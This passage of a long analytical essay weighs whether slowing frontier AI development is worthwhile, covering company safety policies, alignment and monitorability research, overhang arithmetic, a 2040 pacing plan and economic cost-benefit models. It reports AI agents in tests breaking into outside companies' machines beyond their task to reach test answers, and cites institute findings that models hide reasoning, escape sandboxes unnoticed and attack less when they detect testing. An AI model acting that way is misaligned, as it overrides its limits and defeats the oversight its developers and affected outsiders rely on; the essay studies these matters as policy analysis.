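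If the states are right, the suits support premise 2, because OpenAI would have sold a product it had not made safe. But slowing the frontier would be an odd remedy, because the models named in such suits are already in use, and delaying the next one could keep people on the older version longer. Product rules and damages deal with this kind of harm more directly.

The state investigations of the Hugging Face incident are more relevant to the pace of AI. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents. Weil's plan for liability depends on near misses like this one reaching a court. Hugging Face responded by working with OpenAI, and its chief executive thanked OpenAI for collaborating. Cooperation may have been the quickest way to repair the damage, but it produces no punitive award to make other companies more careful.

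### When companies held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but decided not to offer it to the public. It judged that such models could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic gave selected partners access so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Outsiders benefited from the fixes, and Anthropic gave up sales to anyone but the partners.

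The restriction was temporary. *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that on May 28, about seven weeks after the announcement, Anthropic said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and planned to offer models with Mythos-level abilities to all customers within weeks. The delay shows that Anthropic was not simply ignoring the public's interest. But the company kept using the model for its own work, so the decision did little to slow the growth of capabilities. Holding a model back from the public also doesn't protect anyone from accidents in testing, such as the one in which Mythos 5 published malicious software.

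Anthropic has also not been equally open with every outside tester. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the company, for the first time, left the UK AI Security Institute out of its pre-release testing. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. A voluntary safeguard can be valuable, but the company that offers it can withdraw it.

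For safety, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

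Removing the material made particular sense for Moonshot because Kimi is an open-weight model. Anthropic can monitor its customers and withdraw their access, but Moonshot can do neither once people have downloaded the model. Users can remove the model's refusals to help with hacking more easily than they can restore knowledge it never had, although someone with the right data could retrain it. The case is evidence that companies outside America will sometimes hold back too. Moonshot also gave up little, since most customers don't buy a model for its skill at cyberattacks.

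### Safety plans and outside grades

Most frontier companies publish a safety framework, a plan listing which dangerous capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic also takes rivals into account under the weakened policy it adopted in February 2026.

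There is a sensible argument for clauses that let a company relax its safeguards because a rival has none, but it applies to misuse, not accidents. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding an equally capable one protects fewer people. But if a rival's agents might escape from a badly run test, OpenAI adds to the risk for Hugging Face by running its own tests badly too. These clauses should therefore cover only harms that people could cause with the rival's model instead.

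The incidents also exposed gaps in the companies' safety plans. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for hacking ability, although hacking tests caused the company's worst incidents of the year. OpenAI's plan had such a threshold, but the company focused its monitoring on coding agents and its most advanced training runs, and did not monitor every test in which a model used tools. OpenAI is now rewriting its plan.

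In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, outside experts grade AI companies' safety work on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. They use public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers, got a D or a D-minus. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that matches or surpasses people.

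The institute campaigns for a slowdown, so it may have chosen a stricter scale than others would, though independent experts assign the grades. The low marks support premise 2, but a C+ doesn't correspond to any particular chance of disaster. The index is also better at comparing what companies promise and publish than at detecting whether their safeguards work. OpenAI got the same grade as Anthropic seven months before the Hugging Face break-in. Experts who rely on documents and surveys can't see an email that executives set aside, but embedded evaluators might.

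### How much a handful of cases can prove

A skeptic can fairly say that the test incidents did little damage. Hugging Face found its public models intact, and Anthropic's worst case involved a few hundred rows of data. Only about one in 23,500 of the test runs Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in. The companies then published what had happened, paused some of their work and added safeguards, without a new law. On this reading, the industry was learning from minor accidents in the summer of 2026, as other industries have.

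People who are more worried reply that the damage was small because the models could not yet do much worse. The agents gained control of important machines at two AI companies, and more capable ones might get further before anyone noticed. That is plausible, but the agents' goal also limited the damage. They were trying to get the answers to a test and had no reason to destroy anything, so a more capable agent with the same goal might have found the answers sooner. Better AI also helps defenders. Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

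More capable models may also behave better. The newest of the three Claude models was the only one that stopped after identifying its target as real, though Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. When the UK institute replayed its scenario in a follow-up, newer Claude models also attacked less often. But they stated more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less because of the test. Anthropic acknowledges that finding a model's most worrying behavior before release is still difficult.

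A better reply to the skeptic is that the companies corrected themselves mainly after outsiders had suffered, and that OpenAI's own early warnings had not been enough. Correcting mistakes afterward is tolerable when the victim can replace its passwords and rebuild its servers. It would not help after an irreparable disaster, and premise 1 is partly about such disasters.

The known cases also don't show how often frontier AI harms outsiders. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios in September that OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents and was not the only company without one. The same month, New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. Anthropic's victims are known only because the company searched its records. There have therefore probably been more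 incidents than are known, though nobody can say how many more.

The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the industry is safe, because the record is short. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 5 percent a year, three years would pass without one about 86 percent of the time. Small accidents don't settle the question either, because they may have different causes from a large one.

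The break-ins show that frontier AI affects people who neither build nor buy it, but they don't establish that those effects are large. Anthropic's freeze in April and Moonshot's changes to Kimi show that competition sometimes leaves room for caution. Whether companies manage these effects badly enough to satisfy premise 2 depends partly on how much harm a failure could do. For accidents of the size seen so far, a company that usually takes care and sometimes fails may be good enough. If a single failure could kill many people, the warnings that OpenAI's executives set aside are a serious problem even if the company acts on most others.

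## What would extra time achieve?

Premise 3, that slowing down would achieve something useful, depends on how people would use the time. An extra year before attackers get stronger AI doesn't help a hospital if nobody updates its computers in that time. People who want a slowdown mention three main uses for it: researching how to make models behave as intended, building defenses outside AI companies, and making laws and holding public debate.

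### Making models behave as intended

Pachocki divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment is whether a model tries to do what people ask of it. Value alignment is whether it follows general principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar, and he considers this more important in the long run. A company can reward good behavior during training, but the model may not behave the same way in other situations. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people while they broke into computers that had nothing to do with their task. A company can also train a model on examples of well-intentioned thinking, but if it then trains the model hard enough on very difficult goals, the model may learn to turn that thinking into excuses.

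To finish this work, researchers would need a training method whose effects carry over to new situations and a reliable way to check that they do. They have neither, which is why Pachocki thinks no lab can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios reported that Anthropic's Hubinger wrote, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". So nobody can promise that a year or two would be enough, and Amodei claims only that it could greatly reduce the risk.

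Some safety work doesn't require stronger models. Anthropic's freeze in April, when it used ordinary checking to find and fix flawed training tasks, is probably the clearest case so far of a useful delay. New safety methods are harder to separate from general AI progress. Pachocki's examples are training on human feedback, which was key to the early AI assistants, and monitoring a model's written reasoning, which became possible only once models reasoned in writing. He also doubts that anyone will soon have a good theory of how models apply what they learn to new situations, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". A complete freeze could therefore stall this research, which is a reason to slow development rather than stop it.

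Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little from models, but would help now that models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good point about alignment research, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to write laws or prepare for biological attacks.

Amodei's point could also justify delaying a slowdown forever, because the models of 2028 will presumably teach researchers even more. His separate reason for slowing down now is his worry that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The best time to slow down would then be when models are capable enough for researchers to learn from but too weak to do irreparable damage. Nobody knows exactly when that period ends, and 6 to 12 months is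 Amodei's own estimate.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Another reason to think the period may be short is that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often use a second AI to review an agent's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes down as it works. On December 2, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

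The institute ran three kinds of test, which 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) describes:

- Models solved math problems without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra managed problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed six-minute problems.
- Researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.
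- Researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried. The figure for earlier models was below 15 percent.

The institute got the 45 percent figure by testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps. These results show what models can do when someone tells them to, but not how often they do it in ordinary use. Still, the institute had warned in May that oversight might erode, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write that some of the properties have weakened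 faster than they anticipated.

These findings support slowing the growth of capabilities more than delaying releases. Pachocki blames the decline partly on better pretraining, which makes models smarter even when they don't reason in writing. If he is right, stronger models will tend to be harder to monitor, and holding capabilities steady would give researchers more time with models whose reasoning they can still partly read. They could use that time to develop monitors that also examine a model's internal activity, which Pachocki thinks is promising. Delaying a finished model's release would not give researchers this time if the company kept training the next one.

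The findings also make extra time less valuable in one respect. Many people hope to use AI for most of the safety research, and it is harder to trust research from a system that nobody can monitor well.

### Defenses in the outside world

Pachocki thinks the world is "in a narrow window" for using the best available models to secure critical computer systems. How long that window lasts depends on when attackers get equally good tools. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a company gives a new model to defenders first, they may therefore have about half a year before anyone can download a similar one.

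Defenders would have to use the extra time to fix flaws as well as find them. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws, but people still have to test and install the repairs. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who oppose most restrictions on AI models, worry especially about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which lack the capacity to defend themselves. They recommend using AI to test the defenses of such places and paying security experts to report flaws, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

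Defenders can make all of these repairs without waiting for a stronger model. But a stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed, so the work is never quite finished. Slower growth in capabilities would give defenders more time to fix known flaws before a stronger model finds others, provided that attackers' models also improved more slowly.

Protection against biological weapons depends even less on new AI. Someone with instructions from a chatbot still needs materials, special equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help to find the gaps. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI. However, some of the defenses Pachocki has in mind, such as stopping rogue agents as they act,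 will need stronger AI, so a slowdown would delay them.

### Time for laws and public debate

AI can speed up research, but it can't do much to speed up elections or legislatures. To illustrate the problem, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier decision.

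Forethought argues in its paper that people can leave some problems, but not all, to more capable AI. For example, countries would have to agree to share power before superintelligence arrives, presumably because whichever country came out ahead would have little reason to share it afterward. Governments can negotiate such an agreement, or pass a law on outside audits, without a stronger model, but they need time to draft, debate and implement either one. That could easily take longer than Amodei's year or two.

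Legislators may also waste the time. Kapoor and Narayanan write that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is still agree on audits, transparency and legal protection for safety researchers, yet they have not seen concrete federal action on any of these. They blame this partly on procedural obstacles that have grown in the US government over decades. Slowing frontier AI would not remove those obstacles. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that opposes a pause, says people often know what international institutions need to do, and the hard part is getting rival countries to commit. A delay right after an alarming incident may achieve more than the same delay at a quieter time, because legislators are then more willing to act.

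Public debate is even harder to finish than a law. Amodei wants time for debate because "society must have a say in how this technology is used". People would need to know which decisions the debate was meant to settle to judge whether it had lasted long enough.

### Would society learn more slowly?

People discover many of a technology's faults by using it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One reason was that its clues included antibiotic prescriptions, some of which doctors had written because they already suspected sepsis. Similarly, an early Bing chatbot misbehaved in long conversations, which its developers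 apparently hadn't expected people to have.

Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies had to drive them, learn from the results and then try harder conditions. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons this kind of learning is slow: developers have to wait for real failures, and people may not want to be test subjects. If companies held products back, they would learn about those failures later, and schools and hospitals would have less practice with AI when stronger models arrived.

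This is a serious objection to delaying releases, but a weaker one to slowing the growth of capabilities. If companies trained stronger models less often, people would keep using the existing ones and have more time to find faults in them before the next generation replaced them. Jeremy Howard suggests that the leading lab should share its top model and not use it for frontier research, which would let people learn from the newest model too.

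Learning from use also works only when people can recover from failures. A hospital can stop using a bad sepsis tool, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it has spread.

### When a delay survives the overhang

A pause in training can lose its effect as soon as it ends. If companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding better methods during the pause, the first model trained afterward can use all of them. This accumulated progress is called an overhang.

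Forethought's paper estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms were reducing the computing power needed for a given result about 3-fold a year. Together, these trends multiply a training run's effective computing power by about 13.5 each year. Suppose a dangerous level of capability is two years away at that rate, and every company stops training stronger models for the first year.

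| What keeps growing during the pause | Jump when training resumes | Dangerous level reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and ideas | 13.5-fold | After 24 months | None |
| Chips only | 4.5-fold | After 29 months | 5 months |
| Ideas only | 3-fold | After 31 months | 7 months |
| Neither | None | After 36 months | 12 months |

If both chips and ideas keep accumulating during a pause, the world gets no extra time before AI reaches the dangerous level. It may even be worse off, because researchers can't study the models that companies would have trained in the meantime. A longer pause of three years would still put off the danger by a year, but the first training run afterward would jump straight past the dangerous level. A short pause delays the danger only to the extent that it also slows the growth of chips or ideas. Lifland estimates that delaying training by six weeks would gain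 only two or three days, which is close to the first row of the table.

Ideas may not accumulate as easily as the objection assumes. Pachocki observes that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computing power, and that his field is largely an experimental science. A limit that covered research experiments as well as final training runs would therefore slow algorithmic progress too. But the growth rates in the example date from early 2025. If AI has since sped up the search for better algorithms, ideas would account for more of the overhang, and a pause that held back only chips would achieve less than the table shows.

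### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone needs to slow the frontier, because they think AI will change society slowly anyway, even though they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet. New methods have little effect until companies turn them into products and people reorganize their work around those products. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, safety rules slow adoption further.

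Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from use, so how fast the labs improve their methods matters little. Companies do sometimes race to the bottom, but they reply that regulators have dealt with such races before, for example in meatpacking and aviation. They would put most of the effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, because it spreads the defenses across many organizations. A restriction on models relies on one barrier, which could fail after a single breakthrough that made training cheap.

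The Hugging Face break-in counts against part of this argument, because the agents attacked during a test and slow adoption by customers gave Hugging Face no protection. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that an attacker can skip the slow process of adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws, and that these tools became part of the standard defenses even though anyone could download them. They admit that earlier changes of this kind were rough, and that at one point 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

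Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restricting models would gain "at most a few months", which roughly matches AISI's figure for hacking. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that a few months is long enough to repair a lot of software. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare, so their disagreement with moderate supporters of pacing is partly about priorities. They object much more strongly to licensing and to limits on open-weight models because they fear these measures would permanently expand the government's power over research.

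Narayanan (2026) has since said, in a July keynote titled *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework was correct "unless and until" the trend broke, for example through recursive self-improvement. In September, he wrote that it is good for research to keep depending on people, because this gives them chances to stay in control. A closed loop in which AI improves itself without them could take those chances away, and he thinks regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power. He doesn't think anyone is close to creating one, and even if someone does, he expects bottlenecks outside the lab to prevent a sudden leap to superintelligence. Even so, both he and the people who want to pace frontier development now worry about AI improving itself without human involvement.

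The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the labor market but thinks AI is different because its abilities can surprise even its developers. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens also thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong on jobs, but that the more important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

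Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathizes with the skeptics but argues that their best arguments concern how fast and how far AI will change the world, not the direction of the change. None of those arguments is conclusive, so skeptics have to accept that the more alarming view may be right. A slowdown is therefore something like insurance. If AI spreads over decades, people will have time to adapt anyway, and the delay will have achieved little. If it spreads faster, the delay could matter a great deal. Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on how likely each outcome is and how much people lose by waiting.

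### A plan to wait until 2040

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay than Amodei does. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story explicitly meant as a recommendation to governments rather than a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, as wanting the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

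Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, describes how the extra years would be used in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the two countries first move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can inspect. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models up to a ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant people and put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, which Alexander expects to produce tens of billions of years' worth of research. Meanwhile, people debate which values AI should have and how far it should obey governments. Around 2040, the AIs get the final say over a few things, such as whether anyone can launch nuclear weapons, if everyone is very sure they are aligned. Superintelligence comes only after that.

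The plan's main use of time therefore requires models much more capable than those of 2026, but it doesn't assume they are trustworthy. Guards would search people entering and leaving the data centers, and the network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the models did and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander says none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops short of one.

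He also expects people to be able to monitor the models' chains of thought, because companies that are no longer racing would have no reason to hurry toward reasoning that nobody can read. AISI's December findings make this look like one of the plan's more doubtful assumptions. Companies might keep the reasoning readable if they had time to work on it, but so far it has become less informative as models have improved.

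Alexander also worries about waiting too long. Agreements between rivals break down: the New START treaty on nuclear weapons lapsed in 2026 after a suspension in 2023, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country might also hide some of its computing power, and the AI Futures Project calculates that hiding about 1.5 percent could give it a decisive advantage after a little over a decade. Over a longer timescale, the overhang would also return, as chips and algorithms kept improving until a university's computers could train a dangerous model and inspectors could no longer find every project.

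In an online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader feared that researchers would discover a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that silencing researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another contributor preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, guessing that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

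They also disagreed about what people would do with such a long delay. One contributor wanted to use it to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence. The author who replied thought most of the world's population would be very unlikely to have such enhancements even 60 years from now. He suggested more modest preparations, such as better public understanding of AI, reliable lie detectors, and ways to monitor AI projects without invading people's privacy.

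## What would be lost by waiting?

Even if researchers and governments used the extra time well, some people would die waiting for treatments that AI could have found sooner, and others would stay poor for longer. Premise 4 is that a slowdown would be worth these losses, so it depends on how large they are compared with the danger the delay removes.

### The case for speed

Amodei, one of the best-known supporters of pacing, also makes a strong case for speed. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. In his November essay, he writes that he began as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the best way to speed up medical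 research.

Waiting could also delay economic growth. Incomes that grow 2 percent a year double in about 35 years, but if AI raised that rate to 10 percent, they would double in about seven. A delay of a few years could mean that a child in a poor family goes without those gains for most of their childhood. A late scientific result also delays the work that would have built on it.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, goes further and opposes any attempt to pause. This pseudonymous writer considers a future without superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies" of something else. wolajacy also thinks that a short pause could turn into a very long one. In the short run, AI progress depends on huge investment, and investors are easily frightened. Once they left, restarting would be difficult, and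 progress would depend mainly on Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips. A pause would therefore probably mean an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress.

### What a year's delay costs in lives

About 60 million people die each year. If, for illustration, a year's delay postponed advances that would prevent a tenth of those deaths, 6 million more people would die. But the delay may also lower the chance that AI kills everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of that risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, so lowering it by about 0.07 percentage points would prevent as many expected deaths as the delay causes.

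The larger the risk of extinction, the smaller the share of it that a year's delay needs to remove to be worthwhile. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, roughly what Hubinger fears, the delay needs to remove less than a hundredth of the risk. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it needs to remove almost three-quarters.

The break-even point also changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cost of a year's delay | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
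|---|---|---|
| The original example | 6 million lives | 0.07 percentage points |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 30 million lives | 0.37 points |
| Years of life count, and each cure adds 10 years | 60 million years of life | 0.02 points |
| 100 billion future people count too | 6 million lives | 0.006 points |
| Slow drug trials would hold up half the benefit anyway | 3 million lives | 0.04 points |
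| The delay reduces no risk | 6 million lives | It can't break even |

Counting years of life favors waiting if cures mostly help old people. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so they would lose 328 billion years of life through extinction, compared with 60 million through the delay. If AI also let people live for centuries, the 6 million people who died because of the delay would each lose centuries, but so would everyone else in a disaster. The break-even point would then return to about 0.07 percent.

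Counting future generations strengthens the case for caution. Extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a year's delay would harm them very little, since people born long afterward would have the cures either way.

If the benefits come late, the delay still leads to 6 million more deaths, but they happen later. The toll is lower only if something other than AI is holding up the cures. For example, if laboratories already had more promising drugs than hospitals could test, a year without new ones might delay treatment by only a few months. The toll also depends on how long the benefits are delayed, which may be much less than the official delay. If the six-week training delay that Lifland modeled put off the benefits by only two or three days, between 33,000 and 49,000 more people would die in this example.

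In the last row, the delay leads to 6 million deaths without lowering the risk of extinction. That could happen if laboratories wasted the year, or if a less careful rival used it to catch up. But the table leaves out every disaster short of extinction. If a disaster would kill 60 million people, a delay that lowered its probability by 10 percentage points would save 6 million lives on average, even if the risk of extinction stayed the same.

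### Jones on growth and extinction

The example counts lives but not living standards. The Stanford economist Charles Jones compares the two. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. He measures how good a year of life is with a utility function:

*u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)*, or *u(c) = ū + log c* if *γ* = 1

Here *c* is a person's consumption, with today's American average set at 1, and being dead has a utility of zero. The constant *ū* determines how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones chooses it so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, because American figures put a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000. The number *γ* determines how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and it makes an enormous difference:

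| Consumption | Utility if *γ* = 1 | Utility if *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's average | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 55 times as much | 10 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 |

If *γ* is 2, even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is now, which isn't worth a large chance of dying.

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Society should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, a threshold equal to the growth rate divided by the risk. If *γ* is 1, that takes 40 years. People end up 55 times richer if they survive, but there is a one-in-three chance that they don't. If *γ* is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent chance of extinction. Richer people have more to lose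 by dying, and with the higher *γ* the value of life reaches the threshold much sooner. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever value of *γ* is right. Jones calls these risks "completely made up", so the results are useful mainly for seeing what the decision depends on.

His second model has a single gamble. Society can adopt AI, which may kill everyone immediately, or go without it and grow at 2 percent a year. These are the highest chances of extinction that it should accept:

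| *γ* | 10 percent growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column assumes that AI lowers the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Longer life is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, as Jones puts it, so it doesn't lose its value as people get richer. The case for speed is therefore much stronger if AI will cure diseases than if it will only make people rich.

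In this model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but raises it above 90 percent if AI also halves the death rate. In the earlier example, counting future people made waiting look better. The results differ because Jones's society must use AI now or never, so refusing it would deny longer lives to every later generation, which a year's delay would not do.

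Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024) added safety progress to Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*. In 2025 he corrected a coding error that had hidden some cases where a pause was best. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than his tables suggest.

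### Paying for safety instead of waiting

Society can also try to reduce the risk without delaying AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes AI's arrival as given and asks how much safety is worth. US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending around 5 percent of GDP a year. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the death rate was roughly 0.3 percent.

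The right amount to spend also depends on how much the money can reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1 percent chance of extinction over ten years. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, without counting future generations, the best amount averaged above 8 percent and was at least 1 percent in most cases. Spending nothing was best when the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

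If such spending worked, it would be better than a slowdown, since nobody would have to wait longer for a cure. But more money may not improve safety quickly enough. For example, it may not soon produce the reliable alignment checks that Pachocki says are missing. Jones's figures also partly support a slowdown, because people could postpone growth in exchange for safety too. If giving up growth worth 1 percent of GDP removed as much risk as spending 1 percent of GDP on research, the two would be equally worthwhile.

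### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to the risk of extinction from AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), however, he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually unless medicine changes radically.

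Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is roughly 40 years. If success would add only 20 years to each life, the limit falls to 33 percent.

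Usually, though, people can also choose to wait. In Bostrom's next model, safety work lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of other causes. The best moment to launch is when another year of safety work would no longer make up for the chance of dying during that year. The table shows how long to wait:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
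|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes little sense if safety work is very slow, because waiting then achieves little, or if it is very fast, because the work is soon finished. The wait should be longest when the risk is high and falls steadily but not quickly. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the wait, because the extra centuries of life that superintelligence could bring then count for less. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, people should be less willing to wait.

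Bostrom's model greatly overstates how many people would die in the first few years of waiting, because it simplifies by giving everyone a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. That rate produces the right average of 40 years of remaining life, but it also implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. If we put the real death rate of about 0.7 percent into his formula, the eight-month wait in the table becomes more than 11 years. That is too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

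Bostrom then lets the pace of safety work vary over time. He expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the finished system, followed by diminishing returns. He therefore recommends moving quickly until artificial general intelligence exists, then pausing for months or a few years before putting it into wide use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, if the system is five years away and would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone if it could be launched today, the best pause is about nine months. In some scenarios, he would speed up the earlier work so that the burst of safety progress starts sooner.

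Bostrom's plan conflicts with Amodei's plan to slow down earlier, but they may disagree mostly about when researchers will have something worth studying, and Amodei thinks they already do. Bostrom's plan also requires the finished system to be safe enough to study, and METR describes dangers that arise before release.

### Replies to Bostrom

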